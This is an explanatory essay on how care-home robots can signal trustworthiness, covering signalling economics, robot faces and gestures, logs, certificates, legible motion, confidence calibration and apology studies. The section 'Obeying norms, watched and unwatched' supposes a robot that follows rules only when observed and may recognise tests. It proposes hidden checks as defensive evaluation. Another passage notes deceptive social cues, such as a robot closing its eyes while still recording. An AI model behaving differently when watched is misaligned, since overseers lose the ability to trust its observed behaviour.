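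But two vague descriptions can work. Suppose the manager says "limited" for abilities below 30 and "good" for those above. The daughter then guesses the middle of the range, either 15 or 65. If the true ability is 20, the manager would like her to think it is 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, the manager does best to say "limited". If the manager wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no dividing line would work, and the manager would always say "good".

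Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less than this theory predicts. The manager may be honest even when lying would be advantageous, but the daughter can't tell that from what the manager says.

### The condition for a credible signal

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers could learn about applicants' abilities without relying on what applicants claim. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the first group y but the second only y ÷ 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

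- The less able workers don't bother with education if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must be above 1.
- The more able workers get the education if 2 − y* ÷ 2 is more than 1, so y* must be below 2.

Any required level of education between 1 and 2 sorts the workers correctly because education costs the more able workers less, even though it makes nobody more productive in this example.

To be credible, a signal must cost good senders less than they gain from being trusted, and cost bad senders more than they gain. Suppose that being trusted with a medicine round is worth 100 to a deployer, in any currency, and that a good robot gets 1% of rounds wrong and a bad one 20%. The deployer could promise to pay residents a fixed sum for each round the robot gets wrong.

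| Payment per failure | Average cost per round, good robot | Average cost per round, bad robot | Who makes the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 60 | both deployers |
| 1,000 | 10 | 200 | only the one with the good robot |
| 12,000 | 120 | 2,400 | neither |

Only homes with good robots make the promise if the payment is between 500 (100 ÷ 0.20) and 10,000 (100 ÷ 0.01). If half of all robots are good, the daughter starts out expecting a failure rate of 10.5%. At a payment of 1,000, she should lower this to 1% if the home makes the promise and raise it to 20% if it doesn't. At a payment of 300, every home makes the promise, so she should still expect 10.5%.

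These figures assume that every failure leads to a claim. Golding, in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, notes that earlier models of warranties relied on this assumption and examines what happens without it. The assumption is a poor one in a care home, where a confused or half-asleep resident may not notice a missing tablet. If residents claim for only one failure in ten, the promise to pay 1,000 costs the two deployers 1 and 20, so both make it. The payment would have to be between 5,000 and 100,000 for only the deployer with the good robot to promise it. The deployer with the bad robot also has more reason to make claiming difficult. Such problems may help explain why economists who studied consumer goods in the early 1980s found that warranties and quality were only weakly correlated, and not always positively.

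For the promise to be credible, the deployer also has to know how good its robot is and be able to pay claims. A deployer that wrongly believes its robot is excellent will make the promise in good faith, and one that expects to go bankrupt before the claims arrive can promise anything because it does not expect to pay them.

### Costly signals and costly lies

Biologists faced a similar puzzle in animals. A peacock's long tail makes him easier for predators to see and catch, yet peahens seem to prefer it. In *Mate Selection*, Zahavi (1975) proposed that the tail is useful to peahens because it is a handicap. Zahavi argued that a male who survives with one shows strength that a weak male could not fake. This idea became known as the handicap principle, and people often summarise it as the claim that signals are honest because they are costly.

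*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) argues that the costs honest signallers bear are neither necessary nor sufficient to keep signals honest, although many textbooks claim that these costs explain honesty. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) attributes honesty to the cost of cheating instead.

For example, if the good robot never failed, the promise to pay 1,000 would cost its deployer nothing, but the other deployer still couldn't afford to copy it. Conversely, suppose each deployer could impress visitors with a marble entrance hall that costs the equivalent of 50 per round. Both would build it, since both gain 100 from being trusted, and the visitors would learn nothing from the expense.

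A signal can also work when it costs every sender the same, if trustworthy senders gain more from it. Suppose a launch event costs the equivalent of 150 per round. If residents keep using a good robot for years, their initial trust may be worth 300 per round to its deployer. If they abandon a bad robot after a few mistakes, that trust may be worth only 100 per round to its deployer, who then won't hold the event. This only works if residents notice the mistakes and are free to stop using the robot, which is doubtful for some people in a care home.

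### Gestures and faces

People also judge strangers by their movements. Two experiments published in 2012 tested whether such judgements are accurate and whether they extend to robots. In the first, 86 students talked in pairs for five minutes, either face to face or by online chat. Each student then received four tokens, worth $1 each if kept and $2 each to the partner if given away. Students who had met face to face were about 37% more accurate in predicting how many tokens their partner would give than those who had chatted online, although they gave no more themselves.

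The researchers coded twelve kinds of movement in the videos and picked out four: touching one's hands, touching one's face, crossing one's arms and leaning back. The more often people made these movements, the fewer tokens they gave. No single movement predicted this. Because the researchers chose these four after looking at the data, the link could have been a coincidence.

The second experiment used Nexi, a humanoid robot whose movements the researchers could control exactly. Each of 64 people talked with Nexi for ten minutes and then played the token game with it. Nexi made the four movements with 31 of them and different conversational gestures with the other 33. Hidden operators controlled the robot, and the woman who spoke for it did not know which gestures it was making.

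People who saw the four movements rated Nexi about 0.74 points less trustworthy on a seven-point scale than the other group did, but liked it just as much. The less they trusted it, the fewer tokens they expected from it and gave it. But multiplying the researchers' estimates suggests that the movements reduced gifts by only about 0.14 of a token out of four by lowering trust, and they had no other significant effect on gifts.

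Such movements may be informative in people because people often make them without noticing, which makes them hard to suppress. But an animator designed Nexi's movements. A manufacturer can leave crossed arms out of a robot that mixes up tablets as easily as out of one that doesn't, so residents can't tell from the robot's relaxed posture how well it handles medicine.

Faces have the same problem. Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, showed 32 people eight faces projected on a single Furhat robot. The faces varied in eye size, eye shape (round or narrow) and eyebrow thickness. Participants rated each face and decided how many tokens to entrust to it, but never learned how many the robot returned.

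Faces with round eyes averaged 4.31 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.75 for faces with narrow eyes. People also entrusted more money to the round-eyed faces. Eye size made no overall difference, possibly because the large eyes looked unnatural. Some participants called them "alien in appearance". The highest score, 4.55, went to small round eyes with thin eyebrows, and the lowest, 3.33, to small narrow eyes with thick ones.

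The robot was the same every time, so the differences in trust can't have reflected differences in trustworthiness. The sample was small, and Barrow and Moore warn that people in other countries may respond differently. But a manufacturer could run the same test on its own customers and use whatever earned the most trust.

Spence distinguishes signals, which a person can change, from indices, which a person can't. The shape of a human face is mostly an index. It may not be a good guide to character, but a dishonest person can't easily change it. The face of a robot like Furhat is a signal, because whoever controls the robot can change it in software.

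Pagliarani and colleagues describe trust that comes from appearance as "borrowed, not earned". They mention a study in which people rated a visibly faulty home robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but still carried out its irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests. They also note that cuteness makes robot faces seem more trustworthy, and that critics call its use in home robots a dark pattern, a design that steers people against their own interests.

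### Who sends the signal

The robot has nothing to lose if residents stop trusting it. It smiles or says "You can rely on me" because of choices the manufacturer or the home made. The daughter should therefore ask what those organisations would lose if the message turned out to be false.

What a promise to pay for a robot's failures shows may depend on who makes it. If the manufacturer promises to compensate the care home, this is evidence that the manufacturer believes in its robot, but not that the home charges, updates and supervises it. A promise from the home to its residents covers both the robot and the way staff use it. But if an insurer pays the claims and charges every home the same premium, the promise costs careful and careless homes the same, so a resident's daughter can't learn much from it.

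Reputation can replace some of these payments. Spence developed his theory for people who look for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. A chain of forty homes is always looking for new residents and could lose many of them if it lied about its robots. That risk gives it a reason to be honest only if families choosing a home hear about failures.

### Track records, tests and logs

A good track record is hard to fake because an unreliable robot is unlikely to produce one. A robot that fails on 1% of rounds has an 82% chance of completing 20 rounds without a failure, while one that fails on 20% of rounds has only a 1.2% chance. Twenty rounds without a failure are therefore strong evidence that a robot doesn't have the higher failure rate.

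They are not enough to show that the robot is safe with tablets. With the invented values used earlier for a resident's tablets, the robot had to succeed at least 99% of the time. A robot that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 rounds without a failure, so the home would need some 300 faultless rounds to be reasonably sure that its robot meets the standard.

The record also has to be complete. A manufacturer with 100 bad robots has a 69% chance that at least one of them gets through its first 20 rounds without a failure, and it could advertise only that robot's record. A software update can also make an accurate record out of date, because the new version may fail in different ways.

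An independent test avoids the selection problem if the tester chooses the robot and the tasks and publishes every result. If a test costs 20 and passing it earns trust worth 100, the deployer's average gain is 100 times the chance of passing, minus 20.

| Length of test | Good robot passes | Average gain | Bad robot passes | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 98% | 78 | 64% | 44 |
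| 20 rounds | 82% | 62 | 1.2% | −19 |

Both deployers pay the same fee, but the one with the bad robot would almost certainly fail the longer test and lose the money. Both have reason to try the short test. If deployers can repeat it in secret until they pass, the daughter learns nothing from a pass.

If a robot's logs can be inspected by outsiders, a home's refusal to show them may also be informative. Imagine four homes whose robots fail on 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of rounds. Each can show families a log that nobody can alter. If the home with the best robot shows its log, families expect the other three to have an average failure rate of about 12%, so the home at 5% does better by showing its log too. The average for the remaining two is then 15%, which gives the home at 10% a reason to show its log. Only the worst home still withholds its log, and families can infer from this that its robot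 has the highest failure rate.

This argument holds only if families know that the logs exist and notice when a home doesn't offer them. It also assumes that disclosure has no drawbacks, but a care robot's logs contain details of residents' medicines and habits. A good home could withhold them to protect privacy, which would let a bad home use the same excuse. An inspector could solve this by reading the logs in confidence and publishing only the failure rates. The logs also can't show mistakes that the robot didn't detect. If it gave tablets to the wrong woman because it mistook her for someone else, the log may record a successful delivery.

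### Certificates and standards

A certificate's value as evidence depends on what was tested and how well. ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots. It deals with physical hazards such as collisions, so a robot could meet it and still bring someone the wrong tablets. ISO has been revising the standard, so a buyer should check which edition a certificate refers to.

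IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association IEEE, defines levels of transparency that assessors can test for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. A high level means that people can find out what the system did and why. It doesn't mean that the system did the right thing, but a deployer with something to hide has less reason to aim for it.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation of 2023 is due to replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves before attaching the CE mark, but an outside body must assess certain categories, including safety components whose behaviour can change through machine learning. A manufacturer's own declaration resembles cheap talk, except that authorities can penalise a false one.

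If the law requires every robot on the market to have a certificate, the certificate can't help the daughter choose between two robots the way a voluntary one could. The requirement can still protect her mother by keeping the worst robots out of the home.

### Obeying norms, watched and unwatched

Visitors can see for themselves whether the robot waits its turn and knocks on doors. Holthaus (2021), in *How does a robot's social credibility relate to its perceived trustworthiness?*, uses "social credibility" to mean how well a robot obeys the social norms of its surroundings. Holthaus suggests that people may trust a robot more when they recognise that it is being polite on purpose, and that polite signals such as a glance or a friendly remark might help repair lost trust. The paper presents no data to support these ideas, which concern how trustworthy a robot seems rather than how trustworthy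 it is.

Good manners are weaker evidence of trustworthiness in a robot than in a person. Someone who waits patiently every day gives up time, which an impatient or selfish person would find harder to do. But a manufacturer can program a robot to wait in line whether or not it can read a medicine label.

A robot's good manners are useful evidence of its trustworthiness when they depend on an ability it also needs for other important tasks. A care-home robot can serve people with walking frames first just by recognising the frames. But to wake a resident gently because she prefers it, the robot has to recognise her, as it must when it gives her tablets. If it often wakes the wrong person gently, the resident's daughter has good reason to worry that it will also mix up the medicines.

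The robot may also obey a norm only while somebody is watching, even if it has no plan to deceive. A robot that learns from people's disapproval gets none when nobody is there, so it may learn that entering a bedroom without knocking is bad only when someone is in the corridor. Visitors would see perfect behaviour from both this robot and one that always knocks, so even 500 such observations would not help them tell the two apart.

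Checks that a robot can't detect would help a manager distinguish a robot that always knocks from one that sometimes doesn't when it believes nobody is watching. Suppose the second kind fails to knock on 30% of those occasions. Its chance of passing ten hidden checks is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the manager initially thinks the two kinds are equally likely, ten clean checks should make her about 97% sure that her robot always knocks. A sensor on a bedroom door could do the checking, provided the resident agrees to it and the robot has no access to its data.

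A robot that can recognise the testing room or an inspector's visit may behave differently during formal tests, so testers should run some of their checks during ordinary work.

### Whether social cues deceive

If a friendly face raises trust without being evidence of anything, one may ask whether it is honest to give a robot one. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that social robots are deceptive by design. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

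1. A social robot displays states that it doesn't have, such as friendliness or attention.
2. People respond to these displays with social instincts that are partly innate.
3. Their responses influence what they decide to do.
4. People may be unable to resist this even if they know how the robot works.
5. So telling people the facts may not be enough for informed consent.

Robots can strongly influence how people behave. One robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script matched to their cultural background. Another persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own. A robot can also close its eyes while still watching through cameras elsewhere on its body.

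The examples support the third step better than the fourth. To test the fourth, researchers would have to compare people who know how such a robot works with people who don't. Berzuk and colleagues instead offer the analogy of film characters, to whom people form attachments despite knowing they are fictional. This makes the fourth step plausible, but people may be more careful when more is at stake, such as when they trust a robot with their medicine. Residents with dementia are a harder case because they may not remember what anyone has told them about the robot.

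Other researchers see social cues as useful. The researchers who worked with Nexi thought the right gestures could help robots build trust and social bonds with people. Berzuk and colleagues themselves discuss a study in which a child with autism made more eye contact with a small humanoid robot than with his teacher, though the study's researchers also saw a risk of permanent attachment. Pagliarani and colleagues want robots to use cues that show what they are about to do, and recommend that a robot's appearance match its role and abilities.

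Asking what each cue depends on resolves much of the disagreement. If the robot turns its head towards the door only when it is about to go through it, residents who rely on the cue will be right. If it smiles all day regardless of how well it is working, they can learn nothing from the smile. If it closes its eyes while still recording, they will be misled. Designers could keep the cues that change with what the robot is doing and remove those that contradict it.

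The permanent smile is harder to judge. It may make a lonely resident's afternoon more pleasant, and it does little harm if the robot's worst possible mistake is bringing the wrong biscuit. But when the robot brings medicine, the smile could stop her from checking the label. The home could test this by having the robot hand out dummy packets, some with the wrong name, on supervised rounds with the smile on and with it off, and comparing how many of the errors residents notice.

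## How robots can show their limits and answer for mistakes

A resident who gets her tablets from a smiling robot still has to decide for herself when to check the label. The robot could help by showing where it is going, what it can't do and how sure it is. Researchers developed methods for each of these in the 2010s, but most address only one kind of limit.

### Motion that gives the goal away

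Suppose two residents sit side by side at the end of the dining room, and the robot is bringing one of them a nut-free lunch. If it drives straight ahead, a care assistant can't tell which resident it is heading for until it has nearly arrived. If it has picked the wrong one, she finds out when the tray is on the table.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that people tend to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer expects once she knows the goal. It is legible if she can infer the goal quickly and confidently from the first part of the motion. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, explain the calculation. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, so a goal seems more likely the more directly the motion leads towards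 it. If all goals are equally likely at the start, then

P(G | motion so far) ∝ exp(V(start, G) − V(now, G)),

where V is the lowest possible cost of getting from a position to goal G. The cost of the motion so far is the same for every goal, so it drops out. The legibility score averages the probability of the robot's real goal, G*, over the whole motion:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | motion up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt.

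The weight f(t), which could be the time remaining, shrinks as time passes, so an early clue counts more than a late one.

Suppose two residents sit two metres apart, the robot starts four metres in front of the point midway between them, and we measure each path by its length in metres. The robot can drive straight to the resident on the right, or it can swing out so that at the halfway point it is a metre to the right of the straight path.

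| Part of the journey completed | Weight | Probability of the right-hand resident, straight route | Same, with the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 3 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Half | 2 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Legibility score | | 0.59 | 0.69 |

At the halfway point, both routes leave the robot 2.06 metres from the right-hand resident. The detour puts it 3.20 metres from the other resident instead of 2.50, which makes the goal clearer, and adds 44 centimetres to the journey.

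Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. In each video, the dot, robot or arm moved toward one of two objects that stood close together. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewards early correct answers, the legible motions averaged 6.75 and the direct ones 5.73, a statistically significant but small difference. Random guessing would have given 2.5.

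One reason may be that people don't agree on how an efficient robot would move. In a follow-up, the researchers asked five people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was too big to go straight in, and another expected it to move one joint at a time.

The formula always gives a wider detour a higher score, but in a second experiment with 297 usable responses, exaggerating the motion beyond a moderate detour didn't make it more legible. With the most extreme detour, people more often thought the robot was going for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the motion may depart from the expected one. Exaggeration can't help at all when the robot is heading for the middle of three residents in a row, since any detour points to a neighbour.

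Later researchers have mostly looked for better ways to generate legible motion and harder settings to test it in. *Through the Clutter* (2024) tested it on a real robot in a room with people and obstacles, and *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) makes it possible to adjust how strongly the motion hints at the robot's intent. Pagliarani and colleagues would use lights and sounds only to clarify what the motion leaves unclear.

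According to the studies that Wang and colleagues review, legible motion can also increase trust. It doesn't show that the robot does its job well, because a robot can make it clear where it is going and still be heading for the wrong resident. But the care assistant can then see the mistake and stop the robot two metres short of the table.

### Showing what it tried and could not do

A robot that stops in front of a cupboard might have a flat battery, a software fault or a door it can't open. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) wanted a robot's movements to show both what it was trying to do and why it couldn't.

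Their method covers tasks in which the gripper can't move any further, for example because a cup is too heavy. The gripper stays where it is, and the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the movement it should have made. When the cup won't lift, the elbow rises. To find this motion, the software looks for the one in which these three points score highest on

|v₁| × |v₂| × (cos θ)ᵏ,

where v₁ is the movement of the point, v₂ is the movement the gripper should have made and θ is the angle between them. Large movements score higher because people notice them, and a larger k makes the direction matter more. A more obvious approach, copying the change in joint angles that a successful lift would involve, made the elbow go down.

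In pilot studies, people found the attempt clearest when the robot made it quickly, returned at a moderate speed and repeated it three times. The main study used videos of a simulated robot that failed at one of five tasks, such as pushing a shelf or turning a locked door handle. Half of the 120 participants saw the new motion, and the other half saw the robot repeat the failed action. Of those who saw the new motion, 95% picked the right goal, compared with 60% of the others. They also ranked the correct cause second out of five possible causes on average, while the others ranked it about third.

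Participants then compared both versions and rated the expressive one as more trustworthy and a better teammate, although neither could do the task. The higher ratings are partly reasonable, since a robot that shows what is wrong is easier to help, but showing the problem isn't evidence that the robot is stronger.

The method doesn't work when the failure lies in what the robot perceives. The robot could use movement to show staff that a handle is too stiff, but not that it can't tell two women apart. The method also requires the robot to notice that it has failed. In a care home, some attempts are better not acted out, because a robot that pulls hard on a locked medicine cabinet three times may worry visitors.

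### The situations where its choice matters most

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing people how a robot behaves in the few situations where its choice of action matters a lot. Staff could watch the robot in these situations before it starts work. They would learn little from watching it for an hour in an empty corridor, because almost anything it did there would turn out fine.

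Robots that learn by reinforcement often estimate a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. Huang and colleagues call a situation critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t,

where t is a threshold that the designer picks. In the empty corridor, the robot might value driving on at 10, slowing down at 9 and stopping at 8, a gap of only 1 between the best action and the average. When a resident steps out of a doorway, the values might be −50, −10 and 9. The gap is then 26, so this situation goes on the list.

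The researchers trained two programs to steer a simulated car down a busy road. The better one crashed about once every 700 time steps. The other crashed about once every 640 and also failed in some simple situations. The researchers split sixty people into three groups. One group saw ten critical situations for each program, another saw random situations, and the third saw a minute of ordinary driving. Everyone then said how likely they were to take the wheel in new situations. Only the group that had seen critical situations was significantly more willing to take over from the worse program than from the better one. That group also gave the better program higher trust ratings, but the difference was not significant.

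This is a good result for a method that only changes which examples people see, but people still have to notice what the list leaves out. It contains the situations the robot treats as critical, so if the robot has never learned that two residents with the same surname need extra care, a nurse has to notice that this case is missing. An earlier experiment with the video game Pong, with 72 participants, suggests that this is hard. People reacted strongly when the program did the wrong thing in a critical situation, but rated it no lower when such a situation was missing from the examples. Almost half of those who had seen correct examples would have taken over in a situation that the program could handle.

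Staff need a list of critical situations and a list of situations in which the robot is likely to fail, because a situation can be critical without the robot being likely to fail in it. The second list has to come from records of the robot's failures.

### Saying how sure it is

The most direct way to show a limit is to state it. *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, describes an early version of this, in which a humanoid called Simon learned from examples and shrugged when it was unsure. Simon kept every rule that fitted the examples best and answered by a vote among them. Suppose a care assistant shows such a robot a small red cup and tells it that the cup is Ada's. Her cups might be the red ones, the small ones, or only those that are both. When the robot sees a large red cup, one rule gives yes and two give no, so it shakes its head and shrugs at the same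 time.

In a pilot study, this showed promise for making teaching faster and more accurate, though Simon's requests for particular examples seemed to upset the balance of the conversation. Also, if the assistant mislabels a cup, the remaining rules may vote unanimously for a wrong answer, and Simon would nod without shrugging.

A robot's stated confidence therefore helps only if it is accurate, which the home can check by counting successful deliveries. Of 100 deliveries that the robot announces with 90% confidence, about 90 should succeed, though chance alone will often make the number 87 or 93. If only 70 succeed, the robot is overconfident, and a nurse who believes it will check too few trays.

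Even a figure that passes this test can be nearly useless. Suppose 80 of the 100 deliveries go to long-standing residents and 78 of those succeed, while the other 20 go to new residents and 12 of those succeed. In total, 90 deliveries succeed, so "90% sure" is accurate on average.

| What the robot announces | What the nurse checks, if she checks anything below 95% | Mistakes she can catch |
|---|---|---|
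| 90% every time | all 100 deliveries | 10 of 10 |
| 97.5% for old residents, 60% for new ones | 20 deliveries | 8 of 10 |
| 97.5% every time | nothing | 0 of 10 |

The second robot saves her 80 checks and still lets her catch most of the mistakes. The third is worse than a silent robot, because she might have checked the silent one.

Published failure rates have the same weakness as the first robot's announcements. One group in the Pong experiment learned only that the program won 95% of its games, which didn't tell them where it went wrong in the other 5%. A care home would do better to post a short list of failure rates by task and by time of day.

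Pagliarani and colleagues propose a similar check for physical safety. Before acting, the robot predicts a cautious lower bound for its safety margin, such as how far the contact force will stay below the permitted limit. If the designers accept a 5% chance that the real margin falls below this bound, that should happen in no more than about 10 of 200 test handovers. The robot should act only if the bound is above zero, and otherwise take a safe action the designers chose in advance. They also warn that the way a robot presents its confidence changes how people use it. For example, one resident may take "I'm fairly sure" to mean 60%, while another takes it to mean 95%.

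### Explaining an action by the norm behind it

When the daughter asks why her mother got her biscuit last, the robot can answer with a norm: "People with walking frames go first." *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, the paper that ranked rules in priority levels, also describes how a robot could work out such an answer by comparing what it did with the alternative. Serving the mother first would have meant passing over two people with frames, so the robot cites the rule this would have broken.

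The daughter can dispute such an answer, and staff can then correct the rule. Hanson and colleagues found that people also seem to want to hear the norm, at least when a robot refuses a request.

A norm can be a good explanation for a robot's action without being the true one. A language model can produce a respectable reason for nearly anything, including a route the robot chose because the other one was blocked. A planner that compares its options is more likely to give the true reason, since the rules that produced the action also produce the explanation. Staff can test either system's explanations by changing the circumstances. If the robot says that it served the mother last because of the walking frames, it should serve her sooner when nobody has one.

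### Charm and responsiveness

Designers can also try to make a robot's limits easier to forgive. A brain-imaging study tested whether expressiveness has this effect. The wary reactions to an awkward Pepper that Ayaz and colleagues described come from that study. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, and Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes how the study worked.

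Fifty healthy men each talked with the robot Pepper for about two and a half hours while an operator secretly controlled it. Pepper nodded, gestured and made eye contact with half of them, and spoke the same words to the rest without moving. In each of three rounds, participants chatted with the robot, chose the most useful object for a desert island and ranked five paintings. Pepper then argued for a different choice, and the researchers counted how often people changed theirs to match. Its arguments made sense in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, wandered off the subject and gave illogical reasons.

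Reported trust in both versions dropped sharply in the third round, and the robot's influence on decisions fell by more than half. With the expressive version, activity also rose in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds. Participants with more of the hormone oxytocin in their saliva trusted it less. Oxytocin is reputed to promote affection, but the researchers suggest that here it accompanied vigilance.

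It is less clear whether the robot's expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust declined faster and more dramatically with the expressive robot. Drexel University reports that trust fell sharply for both versions, and that lower trust was linked to lower influence only for the expressive one. That link comes from an exploratory analysis, with about 25 men per version. The robot also made its errors after two good rounds, when people may have been tired, and a check with a different order gave only slight support for the pattern. The safer conclusion is that expressiveness did not protect the robot from losing people's trust.

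It isn't clear that the participants' trust became less accurate. A robot that argues illogically should have less influence over decisions. But a resident who refuses her lunch tray because the robot interrupted her is misjudging it, since interrupting people has little to do with carrying trays.

In a pilot study for *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) asked participants to find out who had taken a missing laboratory robot. A small robot called Misty helped them, running its side of the conversation without a hidden operator. In the first task, participants narrowed down 24 suspects by asking Misty yes-or-no questions. In the second, they searched technical logs for the missing robot's location, which Misty didn't know either. A responsive version of Misty offered help and encouragement when people seemed stuck or frustrated, while a neutral version mostly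 answered what they asked.

People trusted the responsive robot significantly more afterwards, but the two groups did not reliably differ in how accurately they solved the tasks. The difference in trust shrank when Misty had trouble understanding speech. The sample was modest, and assignment to the two versions was not fully random because some people dropped out. Still, we would expect these results if encouragement raised trust without making the robot more useful. Alternatively, people may have reasonably valued a more pleasant half hour. A follow-up could distinguish between these explanations by asking participants how many of the robot's next ten answers would be right.

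### Apology, explanation, denial and promise

Sooner or later, the care-home robot will give someone the wrong tray. Researchers usually distinguish four things it could say afterwards:

- apology: "I'm sorry, I gave you the wrong lunch."
- explanation: "I mixed you up with your neighbour because you had swapped seats."
- denial: "That wasn't my mistake. The kitchen put the wrong name on the tray."
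- promise: "I'll check the name with you from now on."

Timing may matter as much as wording. *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) describes an experiment in which 319 people evacuated a virtual office with a robot that had already made a mistake. Apologies and promises could restore trust if the robot made them when it next asked people to follow it, but they didn't work straight after the mistake. In the care home, the robot should say something at the time of a mix-up, but it might do best to mention it again when it brings lunch the next day.

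*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) describes an experiment in which a robot broke a promise to 82 people during a competitive game. The robot then either apologised or denied responsibility, and presented the breach as a matter of either competence or integrity. People were most likely to retaliate when the robot denied a breach of integrity.

These experiments dealt with a single failure. Esterwood and Robert studied repeated failures in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023). People worked with a robot that kept making mistakes and responded to them with one of the four strategies. None fully restored people's ratings of the robot's trustworthiness, ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises were about equally effective after repeated mistakes, and denials were the least effective throughout.

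The participants were behaving sensibly, though this could be read as bad news for robot designers. Three apologies don't change the fact that a robot has made the same mistake three times. It would have been more worrying if an apology had fully restored their trust.

Most studies of trust repair measure whether trust rises again after a mistake, but a care home should care whether a resident's trust matches how reliable the robot is. Suppose that after a mistake, a resident expects the robot to bring the right tray 70% of the time, and a well-worded apology raises this to 90%. The apology has made the resident's expectation more accurate only if the robot actually brings the right tray more than 80% of the time.

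| True success rate | Error in her expectation before the apology | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 points too low | 5 points too low |
| 70% | none | 20 points too high |

When a robot's apology restores a user's trust, her judgment of the robot becomes more accurate if it is trustworthy and less accurate if it isn't. She can't tell which has happened, because an untrustworthy robot can apologise just as easily, so the apology isn't a credible signal.

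Explanations and promises can be more effective if somebody can check them. If the robot explains that it mixed up two residents because they had swapped seats, staff can ask them to swap again and see whether it repeats the mistake. Staff can also test a promise to check names. Suppose the robot used to get 10% of trays wrong and would get 2% wrong if the new check works. It has a 67% chance of making 20 faultless deliveries in a row if the check works and a 12% chance if it doesn't. Twenty faultless deliveries therefore multiply the odds that the robot has kept its promise by about five and a half.

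A robot is sometimes right to deny fault. If the kitchen did mislabel the tray, an apology from the robot would lead the home to fix the wrong thing. The robot should say what it knows, and a manager should be able to confirm it from the robot's log.

People also sometimes trust a robot too much after it fails, like those who followed the faulty guide robot through the smoke. In such cases, an honest attempt to repair trust should make people rely on the robot less. After a mistake with tablets, "Please ask a nurse to check anything I bring you today" is more useful than an apology, and the robot shouldn't carry medicine again until someone has found the cause.

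Some research aims at trust more directly. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm help people mix chemicals. The software varied the arm's speed, height and distance from the person, and kept whichever movement the person said promoted trust more. A classifier then predicted these preferences from body movements and the robot's motion with 84% accuracy. This could make the work more comfortable, and a robot that keeps its distance may well be safer. But the procedure would select the most reassuring movements even if the robot were pouring the wrong chemical, so it also needs a measure of how well the robot does the job.

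A robot should respond slightly differently to breaking a norm than to a technical failure. If it enters a bedroom without knocking, saying "I should have knocked" shows the resident that the rule still holds, while explaining that a door sensor was faulty would not. But the robot can't bear the consequences, so for more serious violations someone from the home should also apologise, explain what will change and make up for any harm.

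### Structured first sessions

Most people learn a robot's limits by encountering them during use. Pagliarani and colleagues compare them to drivers of partly automated cars, who discover what the car can't do when it fails on one of their first trips. They propose "capability onboarding", structured first sessions in which users experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised.

They don't prescribe a programme, but the methods above suggest one for the care home. Staff could ask a new resident how many of ten people the robot will recognise, then let her watch it try. Suppose she says eight or nine, and it recognises six. A robot that recognised 85% of people would recognise six or fewer only about once in twenty sessions, so she has good reason to lower her estimate. She could then watch it deliver ten trays, so she doesn't conclude it is bad at everything. Pagliarani and colleagues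 want people to distinguish in this way between levels of ability and between tasks.

Staff should include both easy cases and some of the robot's worst failures in the session, and tell the resident which are which. Easy cases alone would make the robot look better than it is, but residents who see only its worst failures may refuse help that would be good for them. The session should also come early because, according to Pagliarani and colleagues, people start to infer a robot's abilities from its appearance before they interact with it.

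Nobody has yet tested whether such sessions work or how long their effect lasts. Residents with dementia may forget theirs by the evening, and a visitor or new agency nurse may never have had one. Pagliarani and colleagues also propose a shared set of signals for what a robot can and can't do, which may be more useful to these people. The signals would be standardised, like traffic lights, so that people who have learned them on one robot can read them on the next.

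The robot's abilities also change. A software update may help it recognize faces better while residents still expect six out of ten, or its gripper may wear out while months of lunches without incident make everyone more confident. The home would have to repeat the session after each major update, and perhaps every few months without one.
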